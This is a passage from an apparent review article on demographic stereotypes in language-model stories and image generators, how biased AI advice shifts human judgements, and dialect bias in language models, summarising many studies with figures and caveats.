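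Multiplying the odds in this way does not remove a stereotype. If a model portrays 10% of mechanics and 90% of nurses as women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises those shares to about 26% and 97%. The share of male nurses falls from 10% to about 3%, and nurses are still much more likely than mechanics to be women.

Stories about women can also be more alike than stories about men. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the character's gender, every post-training stage made the content of stories about men more varied. For women, the increase was smaller after the first stage and not statistically significant after the other two.

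*Neutrality Bites* (2026) cites research by Gillespie in which leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often gave the subject of an ambiguous story no gender. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) reports that, across about 150,000 children's stories from five LLMs, prompts that included stereotypical traits led to less gender bias than neutral prompts.

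Van der Linden and colleagues found that, on average across occupations and models, the share of Hispanic workers among the invented characters was 17 percentage points higher than in labour statistics, and the share of Asian workers was 12 points higher. The share of White workers was 31 points lower and that of Black workers nine points lower. Part of the White shortfall is probably because the statistics can count one worker in several categories, such as White and Hispanic, while the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of their characters.

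The shortfall of Black workers is smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion, because Black workers are a much smaller share of the workforce. They were almost absent from many occupations and visible in only a few, such as security guards and bus drivers in GPT-4's profiles. By contrast, almost all housekeepers were Hispanic in all four models, about 48 percentage points above the real share.

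The same profiles also showed little or no gender pay gap. In the 25 occupations with usable figures, US men earn a median of about $7,600 a year more than women. Three of the four models typically gave men and women in the same job identical salaries, and Gemini's median gap was $750. These models are no longer current. The researchers also used only one prompt, and different wording might have changed the shares.

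### Ethnic and religious stereotypes in stories

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence on ethnicity and religion. The researchers, most of whom work for the AI security company Giskard, asked 23 LLMs, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, to write stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one of 79 traits, such as a high income or a particular religion, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent everything else. This produced 28,440 stories per model, or about 650,000 in total. Three LLMs then read every story and recorded the character's gender, religion, job and 16 other attributes.

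The researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often. Their measure, lift, compares how common trait b is among characters with trait a and among all characters:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

They kept a pair if its lift was at least 2 and chance was an unlikely explanation. Suppose 2% of all characters are Jewish but 5% of high-income characters are. The lift is 5% divided by 2%, or 2.5, so the pair qualifies. Yet 19 out of 20 high-income characters are not Jewish, so someone who reads a handful of these stories will notice nothing odd.

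The analysis found 1,580 such pairs. Many were harmless, such as old people being retired, so the researchers asked 247 people in the UK which pairs reinforced a harmful stereotype. They counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5. Every model produced harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, alongside about 200 harmless ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to finance, and ten made high-income characters disproportionately Jewish. A quarter of the harmful pairs appeared in at least half of the models, and more capable models did no better than others.

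The stereotypes also changed with the language of the prompt. About half of the harmful associations that models produced appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so testing only in English would miss many of them. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. They linked rural life to illiteracy almost only in languages with ties to developing countries.

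Lift does not measure how common a stereotype is in absolute terms. The number of harmful pairs also depends on who judges them. The raters were British and nearly 90% White, and the researchers expect that they missed some stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. A pair can also reflect a third trait. In English, for example, harmful associations with Christians seem to arise because the models connect Christianity with working-class Latin American immigrants.

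The models rated the same pairs less severely than the human panel did when the stereotypes were about religion or immigration status, and slightly more severely when they were about gender. The researchers point out that gender has long been a focus of fairness research and safety training.

Some stereotypes consist of traits that look harmless one at a time. *From Myth to Model* (Gutman and Gilead, *American Psychologist*, 2026) examines AI-written characters with Jewish names. Jeffay (2026) describes the procedure in *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds*. ChatGPT supplied 126 typically Jewish names, such as Ethan Katz, and 126 non-Jewish ones, such as Tyler Johnson. It then wrote a 100-word biography for each, including good and bad qualities, a home and an occupation. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion, then asked a different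 model to rate the characters.

A second model rated characters who had originally been given a Jewish name as more competent, privileged, dominant and self-controlled, but less warm and likeable. People in the US rated the same characters similarly. Neither the second model nor the human raters saw the names, so the difference must have been in the biographies.

Competence and self-control are positive traits, but combined with power and coldness they resemble the antisemitic image of the Jew as a "puppet master", as the researchers explain in Jewish News' *AI chatbots found to mirror antisemitic stereotypes, Israeli study warns*. The comparison may not isolate religion completely, because names like Tyler Johnson and Kyle White can also suggest a social class, which could explain some of the difference in competence and privilege.

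In 2021, Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a". About 66% of the continuations involved violence, far more than for any other religious group they tested (recounted in Mohammad and Sheikh, *MIRAGE*, 2026). One violent continuation might have been an accident, so the researchers could show that it was typical only by repeating the prompt and comparing the results with those for other groups.

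GPT-3 dates from before developers made much use of post-training, so the 66% figure can't be assumed to hold for current models. *MIRAGE* proposes a test of six newer models, but it labels the numbers in its results table "illustrative placeholders", so they can't be used as evidence. Le Jeune and colleagues found harmful associations with Muslims in models from 2026, more of them in Portuguese than in Spanish.

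In August 2026, a French-language video drew attention to similar differences in the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude présentent des biais racistes* (Saliou, 2026) describes how the comedian Alicia C'est Tout typed that she was alone with an Italian. The summary suggested that she enjoy the Italian charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. When she replaced "Italian" with "Algerian", the summary gave her emergency numbers in its second sentence, in case she felt in danger. Either answer could pass as sensible advice, so the bias is visible only when someone compares them.

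Saliou extended the test to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. To varying degrees, all three were more favourable to the Western nationalities tested than to several African ones, and all three presented Roma ("gitans" in the prompts) as dangerous. A journalist's test like this shows that such answers occur, but not how often. LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026) linked the episode to *StereoTales*, which provides quantitative data, but on stories rather than search summaries.

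### Image generators, past and present

Much of the best-known evidence on pictures comes from image generators that have since been replaced. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which the *Washington Post* asked Stable Diffusion XL for pictures of a person receiving social services. Everyone shown was non-White, and most had dark skin, although 63% of American food stamp recipients were White.

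*Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) compared four versions of Stable Diffusion by generating 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. Men made up 77% of the people in pictures from the two oldest versions, 81% in those from Stable Diffusion XL and 70% in those from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Women were underrepresented even in jobs where they are the majority. For example, 82% of US social workers are women, but only 22% of the social workers in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were. The LLMs in the story experiments erred in the opposite direction, so findings about text don't necessarily apply to pictures.

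In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Balestri requested 1,600 photorealistic pictures from each of two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, as they stood in January 2026. The prompts described the subject only as "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone". A face-analysis program classified 96% of the people as White. It found no Black or Asian people in Google's pictures, and 38 Black and six Asian people in OpenAI's.

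The two generators had opposite gender defaults. Women made up 94% of the people in Google's pictures but 29% in OpenAI's. Pooling the pictures gives 61.5% women, which looks like a moderate imbalance but describes neither generator. The results also depended on the prompt's wording, with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drawing men 99% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% of the time for "someone".

The figure of 96% White may be somewhat too high. Balestri also measured skin colour directly and found a fair number of medium skin tones in Google's pictures, so the classifier may have labelled some people White whom a viewer would not. He suggests that make-up and lighting explain part of the variation. Even so, the classifier would have to have mislabelled a great many people for the pictures to show a varied group.

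### The dispute over the baseline

A researcher needs a baseline to judge whether a group's share of outputs is too high or too low. Hacker and colleagues mention two kinds. An empirical baseline uses actual shares, such as the current percentage of women in a job. A normative baseline sets a goal, such as equal numbers of women and men.

The main argument for using actual shares is accuracy. A company that plans a product around 1,000 typical customers invented by an LLM will plan badly if they are unlike its real customers. But the actual shares are partly a result of past discrimination, and a model that copies them may make that result seem natural. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore use labour statistics as a description, not an ideal.

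A group's actual share also depends on the category and the population. Gupta and Brown note that women are 48% of US scientists overall, but about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. A request for "a scientist" doesn't specify which of these the user has in mind. For "a person", even the country is unclear. Most Americans are White, whereas most people in the world live in Asia.

Giving each group an equal share of outputs requires no statistics and shows groups in jobs where they are rare, which could influence what viewers think possible. But it requires a list of groups. Giving four ethnic groups 25% each would greatly exaggerate the size of some and leave out everyone who belongs to none of them. Equal shares can also hide real inequality, since a reader who sees as many female as male chief executives may conclude that no problem remains.

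The table applies both baselines to results from the studies above and, for comparison, to an imaginary model whose outputs exactly match US labour statistics for nurses.

| Output | Women in output | Actual share | Gap to actual share | Gap to equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, lowest figure among four LLMs | 59% | 23% | +36 points | +9 points |
| Software developers, Gemini 2.5 | 85% | 20% | +65 points | +35 points |
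| Scientists, four Stable Diffusion versions | 1–18% | 48% | −47 to −30 points | −49 to −32 points |
| Nurses, imaginary exact copy | 87% | 87% | 0 | +37 points |

Whether the outputs for chefs and nurses count as skewed depends on the baseline. The outputs for software developers and scientists are far off by either baseline, as are those for housekeepers, who are almost all shown as Hispanic. The dispute over baselines therefore doesn't cast doubt on the most extreme results.

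A model that makes every nurse a woman overstates the actual share of women by only 13 percentage points, but it leaves out all the men. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also measured how varied the characters within each occupation were. Le Jeune and colleagues avoided outside statistics by comparing characters who have a trait with the other characters that the same model invents. Their method also picks up real differences between groups, so they needed people to judge whether the differences it found were harmful.

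### The Gemini images of 2024 and correction by instruction

In February 2024, Google apologised after Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse US Founding Fathers, Nazi soldiers and popes. The pictures were wrong because they didn't match the historical groups requested. The Founding Fathers were all White men, and historians know a good deal about who served in the German army. The pictures would still count as a success if the only test were whether each racial group appeared equally often.

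The case also shows why accuracy matters to minority groups. A picture of a diverse group of Founding Fathers hides that they shut other people out of power. But groups' actual shares may not be the right baseline for every request. A request for "a doctor" refers to nobody in particular, so the model has to invent someone. A reasonable rule is to follow the facts when a request refers to particular people or a historical group, and to debate whether outputs should reflect actual or equal shares only when the request leaves the choice open.

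Simple corrections do not make this distinction. One common method adds an instruction to the user's prompt, asking for people of different genders and ethnicities, before the prompt reaches the image generator. If the system always adds this instruction, it will alter a picture of the Founding Fathers just as it alters a picture of a doctor.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that two methods of increasing diversity in pictures of historical events lowered the accuracy of the participants' demographics by about 11% on average. Google's problem also appeared in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which produced an inaccurate racial mix of Founding Fathers when the researchers added a diversity instruction. Adding relevant historical information to the instruction made the pictures considerably more accurate.

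*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the image generators it tested showed too little diversity without correction, but that many correction methods changed traits the user had explicitly requested. The better methods took context into account. One had a language model rewrite the prompt to add variety only in traits the user had left open.

Instructions can help with text too, but their wording matters. Le Jeune and colleagues compared a neutral story prompt with one that encouraged diverse, inclusive characters and one that prohibited stereotypes. Encouraging diversity and inclusion made little difference, but prohibiting stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations.

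Broader efforts to diversify a model's output can also leave its strongest stereotypes in place. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the workers Gemini 2.5 invented were almost as racially varied within a typical occupation as real workers, which they attribute to Google's efforts to make its output more diverse. Yet 96% of the cooks and 99.9% of the housekeepers it invented were Hispanic.

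## What readers and the people portrayed take from stereotyped output

When an LLM makes a fictional housekeeper Hispanic, the story leads to discrimination only if it changes how a real person thinks or acts. A reader might later turn down a Hispanic applicant for an office job, or a Hispanic pupil might stop considering one. Anyone who claims that stereotyped output harms people's job prospects or health needs evidence of such changes, unlike those who object to a demeaning portrayal as harmful in itself.

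Readers can act on a model's bias by following its advice on a single decision, without thinking any differently afterwards. They can also learn the bias and apply it later, when no model is involved. There is much stronger evidence that people follow biased advice than that they learn lasting biases from it.

### Following biased advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the US played recruiters for 16 jobs. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three candidates. Two résumés belonged to White men, two to equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and one to an unqualified decoy. The researchers discarded every round in which someone picked the decoy, so each remaining set of picks had two candidates from one group and one from the other. Participants saw no advice in their first round, then saw simulated AI recommendations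 whose bias the researchers had set.

The table shows the results for the eight well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
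| Severely biased against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. If 75% of choices favour White candidates by two to one, each White candidate has an 88% chance of selection and each of the others 63%. The impact ratio is then 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. When participants chose alone, however, they showed no racial preference in these jobs.

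The experiment made the AI's advice easy to follow. The candidates were equally good, time was short and no real job was at stake, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI choose between them. A recruiter who has to work with the person hired might compare candidates more carefully. But previous hiring experience made no clear difference, and even participants who thought the recommendations were poor changed their choices when the bias was severe. The researchers took the moderate level of bias from three LLMs they had used to match résumés to job descriptions, and other models may be more or less biased.

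Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status before seeing any résumés. Choices that went against stereotypes rose by about 13%, but the separate comparisons behind this figure were not statistically significant.

People do not always copy an AI's bias. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) describes an experiment by Peng and colleagues in which people matched biographies to occupations with help from a gender-biased model. With one type of model, the joint decisions were less biased than those of either the people or the model alone, but with a simpler type they were more biased. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of child-welfare calls, a model's recommendations narrowed the gap between how often staff referred Black and White children's cases for investigation.

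Advice can also affect how people judge a stranger's character. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed participants photographs of young White adults and asked them to choose traits that fitted each face. Participants already tended to choose stereotypically male traits for men and female traits for women. Stereotyped recommendations strengthened this tendency, and recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes reversed it. Character descriptions written by GPT-3.5 had similar effects.

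The second of the two experiments with single-word recommendations had 191 participants. Their final bias equalled 46% of the bias in the stereotyped recommendations and 29% of the bias in the counter-stereotyped ones. Participants' own bias may explain part of this difference, because it added to the stereotyped recommendations and worked against the counter-stereotyped ones. But participants also accepted "female" traits for men less often than "male" traits, while for women they accepted both equally often.

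### Learning a bias

To test whether people have learned a bias, researchers need to measure the judgements they make before seeing any advice. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) did this with a task that had correct answers. Participants briefly saw 12 faces and said whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but an AI trained on slightly biased human answers called 65% of all the groups more sad.

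New participants answered each picture, then saw the AI's answer. Over the course of 300 pictures, their first answers shifted towards the AI's bias. They called 50% of the pictured groups sad before seeing the AI's answers, and 61% in the last block of pictures. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. When the researchers told participants that the AI was a person, the figure reached only 55%, so trust in AI seems to explain part of the effect.

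The bias people learn from an AI can be much smaller than the AI's own. In another task, participants estimated the percentage of dots moving from left to right, while an algorithm gave answers about 25 percentage points too high. Participants' estimates rose by two points, or 8% of the algorithm's error. An accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate. Participants believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but both had influenced them equally.

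Glickman and Sharot then tested a social stereotype in an experiment with 100 people. Participants saw six photographs at a time, of a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, in sets of three shown for 1.5 seconds each. White men appeared in 85% of these pictures. When participants repeated the task, the share of choices going to White men rose from 32% to 38%. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, it went from 28% to 27%.

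More than half of the increase came from a drop in the share of Asian women, from 20% to 17%. The share of Black men fell by only one point, but it started at 6.6%.

This is the most direct evidence that stereotyped pictures change how viewers judge other people, and the researchers replicated the result in a follow-up experiment. Its obvious weakness is that participants had just seen dozens of pictures labelled as financial managers when they had to guess who was one. Some may have treated the pictures as information about the job, or as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The researchers also did not ask them to hire, promote or trust anyone.

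Seeing AI-generated faces can affect how people judge real job applicants, at least where looks are concerned. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, 570 people assessed candidates for a customer-service role. Those who first saw AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates lower than other participants did, which suggests that the generated faces had raised the standard of comparison. The result does not show that people learn ethnic or gender stereotypes in the same way.

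### Writing with a biased assistant

People who write with an AI's help put some of its output into their own words. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, which affected the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey immediately afterwards.

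*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two later experiments with 2,582 people that confirmed this for other topics, such as the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position on a five-point scale. Even those who accepted none of its suggestions moved. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and a warning that AI can make mistakes did little to reduce the shift.

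Experiments on stereotypes have found weaker effects than experiments on policy views, such as views on the death penalty. An assistant can give arguments for a policy that it can't give for a stereotype. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories, most of them with a tool that suggested the next word. Stereotyped suggestions, such as "he" for a doctor, did not significantly change the characters' gender. Writers already followed the stereotype without any suggestions, writing about more than six male doctors for each female doctor and almost 15 male presidents for each female president.

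Suggestions that contradicted the stereotype had more effect. With these, the ratio of men to women fell to 2.4 to 1 for presidents and 1.2 to 1 for doctors. Only 74 of the 414 participants wrote without suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the stereotyped suggestions.

Liu, Lee and Bai (2026), in *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, studied the effects of an AI assistant's writing suggestions up to the hiring decision. They asked 672 people to write assessments of two candidates for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. The assistant's suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer they were neutral, stereotypically female ("supportive") or stereotypically male ("analytical"). Participants accepted about three-quarters of the suggestions.

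The female-stereotyped suggestions made participants describe Jennifer as warmer and rate her technical skills slightly lower. They did not significantly change how often participants chose her for the job, which was 40% of the time with these suggestions, 41% with neutral ones and 45% with male-stereotyped ones.

Jennifer's average salary offer was $984 below John's with neutral suggestions, $671 below with female-stereotyped ones and $356 below with male-stereotyped ones. Only the last gap was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the male-stereotyped suggestions reduced the disparity, but a gap can be significant in one group and not in another even if the two gaps barely differ. Fewer participants said they would enjoy working with Jennifer when the suggestions were male-stereotyped.

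### Effects on the people portrayed

Members of a stereotyped group read AI output too. In *The Psychosocial Impacts of Generative AI Harms*, Vassel, Shieh and colleagues (2024) analysed 150,000 very short stories about American pupils, written by five LLMs that newer models have since replaced. Pupils named Maria struggled and needed help in about 93% of their stories, while pupils named Sarah were high performers who helped others in about half of theirs. Only 47 stories mentioned Native Americans, and more than three-quarters of those treated them as a historical topic for pupils to study.

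Vassel and colleagues argue that such stories could weaken pupils' sense of belonging and harm their schoolwork. They analysed the stories but did not show them to pupils, so their argument relies on earlier psychological research. Some of that research is closely related, such as studies of how Native Americans respond to romanticised portrayals, including sports mascots. Other parts depend on the theory of stereotype threat, which holds that people perform worse when they fear confirming a negative stereotype about their group.

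In a 1999 experiment by Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady, Asian-American women did better on a maths test after a reminder of their Asian identity and worse after a reminder of their sex. Two teams repeated the experiment in 2014. Gibson, Losee and Vitiello found a significant effect only after they excluded participants who didn't know the stereotypes, and Moon and Roeder found no support for the original result. In 2018, Flore, Mulder and Wicherts reported a preregistered study of 2,064 Dutch secondary-school pupils, which found that stereotype threat had no effect on girls' maths scores.

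These results make stereotype threat a weak basis for predicting that an AI-written story will lower a reader's test score, though they don't prove that it never occurs. The other possible harms, to belonging and ambition, don't depend on the theory. Liu and colleagues cite research in which an hour with a female role model made girls in their last year of school 30% more likely to enrol in an advanced science or technology course. If a brief encounter can raise ambitions, a steady lack of such examples might lower them, though a visit from a scientist is a much stronger experience than reading a paragraph about one.

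Research on everyday discrimination suggests how small slights could add up. Bécares and Zhang studied 1,613 older women in the US, who reported how often they experienced things like poor service or a lack of courtesy. According to Public Health Post's *Discrimination Adds Up*, about a fifth of the women were in the group that reported the most discrimination. This group also had the most symptoms of depression, at the start and during the study. Women in this group were more likely than those in the other groups to be Black or Chinese-American.

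The link may run in both directions, because a depressed person may notice or remember more slights. And the women were reporting how other people treated them, so a stereotyped story about someone else may not have the same effect on health.

People may also react less strongly to an AI than to a person. In experiments described in *For Me or Against Me?*, people who received an unfavourable decision considered it fairer and were more willing to accept it if it came from an AI. If the same applies to stereotypes, those produced by an AI may hurt less and provoke fewer complaints.

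### How long the effects last

Almost all of these experiments measured effects within a single session, often about 20 minutes long. Glickman and Sharot showed that a bias can grow over 300 pictures, but they did not test whether it lasted until the next day, and they call for research on this.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Baumler and Daumé describe, people decided how much to bid for a rental house with advice from a biased AI. When the AI explained its suggestions, the bids became more biased against Black hosts. The effect disappeared once participants stopped receiving suggestions, so they had apparently not learned the bias.

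A bias from daily exposure to stereotyped output levels off if a fixed share of it fades each night. If each day shifts a recruiter's preferences by one point, the total never exceeds 2 points when half fades overnight, but approaches 20 when only 5% does. If all of it fades, a year of exposure leaves the recruiter no more biased than a day does. None of the experiments described here gives a good estimate of how much of the bias from AI output fades overnight.

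Even a bias that disappears overnight can do harm if a recruiter uses an AI tool when deciding on candidates. The tool could then disadvantage the same group every working day, even if people learned nothing from it.

Research on reducing prejudice gives some reason to expect the effects of stereotyped output to fade. Baumler and Daumé note that examples which contradict a stereotype can weaken unconscious biases for a short time, but that lasting change is difficult to achieve. If deep-seated attitudes are hard to improve deliberately, they may also be hard to worsen through accidental exposure to stereotypes. Children could be an exception. Glickman and Sharot suggest that children may adopt an AI's biases more readily because their ideas are less settled.

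### What people would see without AI

People already learn stereotypes from films, books and conversation. Someone who assumes that presidents are men learns little from AI output that repeats the assumption, which would explain why stereotyped word suggestions made so little difference. The people interviewed for *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025) interpreted generated pictures partly through people they knew, so AI output may have more influence on views of groups that a reader rarely meets.

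Stereotyped output can strengthen a stereotype that people already hold. In the experiments by Allan and colleagues, stereotyped advice increased participants' existing gender bias. Glickman and Sharot point out that an AI's judgements contain less random variation than people's, which makes a bias in them easier to learn. One widely used model can also repeat the same association in all its stories, whereas a hundred novelists will have somewhat different prejudices.

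The effect of AI output also depends on what it replaces. Recent LLMs often write about women in jobs that people tend to imagine men doing, so a reader who switches from human-written to AI-written stories might see fewer male doctors. The same reader might also see more Hispanic housekeepers. The switch could help one group and harm another, and a researcher who compares AI output only with a perfectly balanced alternative can't detect any improvement over human writing.

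AI can also remove cues to a writer's identity. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 11,091 readers judged political texts without knowing who wrote them or whether AI had helped. Writers seemed more competent and more demographically privileged when they had AI assistance. This might protect a minority writer from a prejudiced reader, but it would do so by making the writer seem to belong to another group. Many writers in the study objected to such distortions, although they still preferred the AI-assisted text.

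### What a study of long-term exposure would need

A convincing study would randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant, which they would use for months in their ordinary work or schooling. Making an assistant more prejudiced would be unethical, but researchers could give one group the usual model and another a version with fewer stereotypes. A third group would use no AI, to show what people read and write without it.

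The researchers would have to record what each person saw, since two users of the same model may request very different things. They would then need to test participants without the assistant, soon after the exposure ends and again weeks later. The tests should include decisions about people, such as which applicants to interview, because people's impressions may change without changing their decisions. The study would also need enough members of the stereotyped groups to measure how the output affects their own ambitions and well-being.

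Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. The difference between the viewers of Stable Diffusion's pictures and the control group was 0.46 standard deviations, which takes about 76 people per group to detect. If a tenth of that effect remained after several months, detecting it would take a hundred times as many people, or about 7,600 per group, not counting extra participants to make up for dropouts.

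## Unequal answers and generated documents that later decisions rely on

A generative model can leave people worse off without changing what anyone believes about them, for example by giving some users worse answers. Someone could get slightly colder or less complete replies because of their dialect or writing style, whether they ask about homework, a rash or a tenancy agreement. A model may also write a reference letter or summarise a patient's notes, and an employer or doctor who never used the model then relies on the document.

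Suppose a model answers 90% of one group's questions correctly and 88% of another's. A member of the second group who asks 1,000 questions a year gets 20 more wrong answers than a member of the first who asks as many, and can't notice the difference without seeing other people's answers. Most of those 20 errors will do little damage. But if one leaves a pupil confused about fractions, the harm accumulates because next year's algebra will be harder to learn.

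### The matched-guise method

In a matched-guise test, a method dating from 1960, people hear the same passage in two accents and judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for LLMs in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, using written text instead of speech. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and translations of them into standard American English. The opening of one tweet, "I be so happy when I wake up", became "I am so happy when I wake up". The prompts never mentioned race.

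The researchers put each tweet into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and looked at how probable the model considered various adjectives as the next word. To measure how closely a model links an adjective x to the dialect, they essentially averaged this quantity over all the pairs:

log( P(x | tweet in African American English) / P(x | same tweet in standard English) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.3% after the first version and 0.2% after the second, the ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is about 0.4. A positive average means the model associates the word more with the dialect.

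The adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most closely to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All the models tended to match its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. Among defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures are better evidence of what the models associate with the dialect than of how the models would affect real verdicts.

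When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the same models gave much more favourable descriptions. Post-training seemed to widen this difference. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was also trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of openly stated stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while the average for stereotypes prompted by the dialect stayed close to −1.1. But *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method and found unfavourable associations even when the prompts named African Americans.

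Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know about it, but take no comparable steps against dialect prejudice. Training data also contains little African American English. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite Deas and colleagues, who found it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. They also cite Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English.

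A correspondence audit based on names can't detect this kind of bias, because both versions of an application use the same standard English.

### Dialect bias in newer models

Hofmann and colleagues tested models that are no longer current, the latest being GPT-4. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten later models, including GPT-5 Mini, in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*. They paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, with versions in standard German. Each model read both passages in a pair, wrote a short profile of each writer and recommended, for example, which writer should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which a stall hiring farmworkers.

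The researchers measured bias as the share of decisions that followed the stereotype minus the share that went against it. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on decisions related to education, so it followed the stereotype more than 95% of the time. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family. Random spelling and word errors in standard German generally produced less bias than dialect did, so the models were not just reacting to unusual text.

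These scores probably exaggerate how differently the models rate the two writers. The models had to assign one writer to each stall, so a model that rated the dialect writer only slightly more likely to be a farmworker would get the maximum score of 1 if it always assigned the writers on that basis.

Another experiment shows how much dialect bias can depend on whether models rate texts separately or together. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets that Hofmann and colleagues used, scoring them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, the gaps between the two versions were mostly small to moderate. The average gap was 0.59 to 0.69 times the standard deviation of the gaps for articulateness and below 0.2 times for determination.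 When the models saw both versions at once, the gaps generally grew, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Some other versions of Llama did not show a consistent increase.

A recruiter who asks a model to rank several cover letters may therefore get a more biased result than one who asks it to rate each letter separately. In both experiments, naming the dialect often made the bias worse. Post-training may have taught models to be more careful about race than about dialect.

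A model can also treat a dialect as a mistake to correct. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open models chose between continuations of real tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The models also labelled the sentiment of 17,479 tweets and their standard English translations as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model.

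Mistranslations could explain some of these differences. But for Gemma 3, the most consistent model for which figures are given here, the rate fell only from 15% to 13% when the researchers limited the test to examples with stable translations. A different label is not always worse, but a company that uses sentiment to decide which complaints are urgent could misjudge some customers more often than others.

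Users may, however, want replies in standard English. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) gave models 100 excerpts from recorded conversations between African Americans. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised five grammatical features of African American English very well, yet it used the dialect least when it continued the conversations. The researchers consider this a gap to close, but they also cite Finch and colleagues, who found that speakers of the dialect rated chatbots lower the more the chatbots used it.

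None of these dialect experiments tested a model released in 2026. Since larger models often did worse than smaller ones, it would be unwise to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

### Who gets worse answers

A model's prejudice about a user matters less to that user if its answers are equally good. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study of its own products, took real ChatGPT requests and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. Another model then compared the answers, across millions of chats and six OpenAI models.

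The study found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or other quality measures by gender or race. Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs of answers reinforced a harmful gender stereotype, although the rate was above 2% for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across four models, bias was about 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, than before it. Given only the prompt "What is 44:4", an early version of GPT-4o mini mentioned infants to a user named Melissa and chromosomes to one named Anthony. The finished model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

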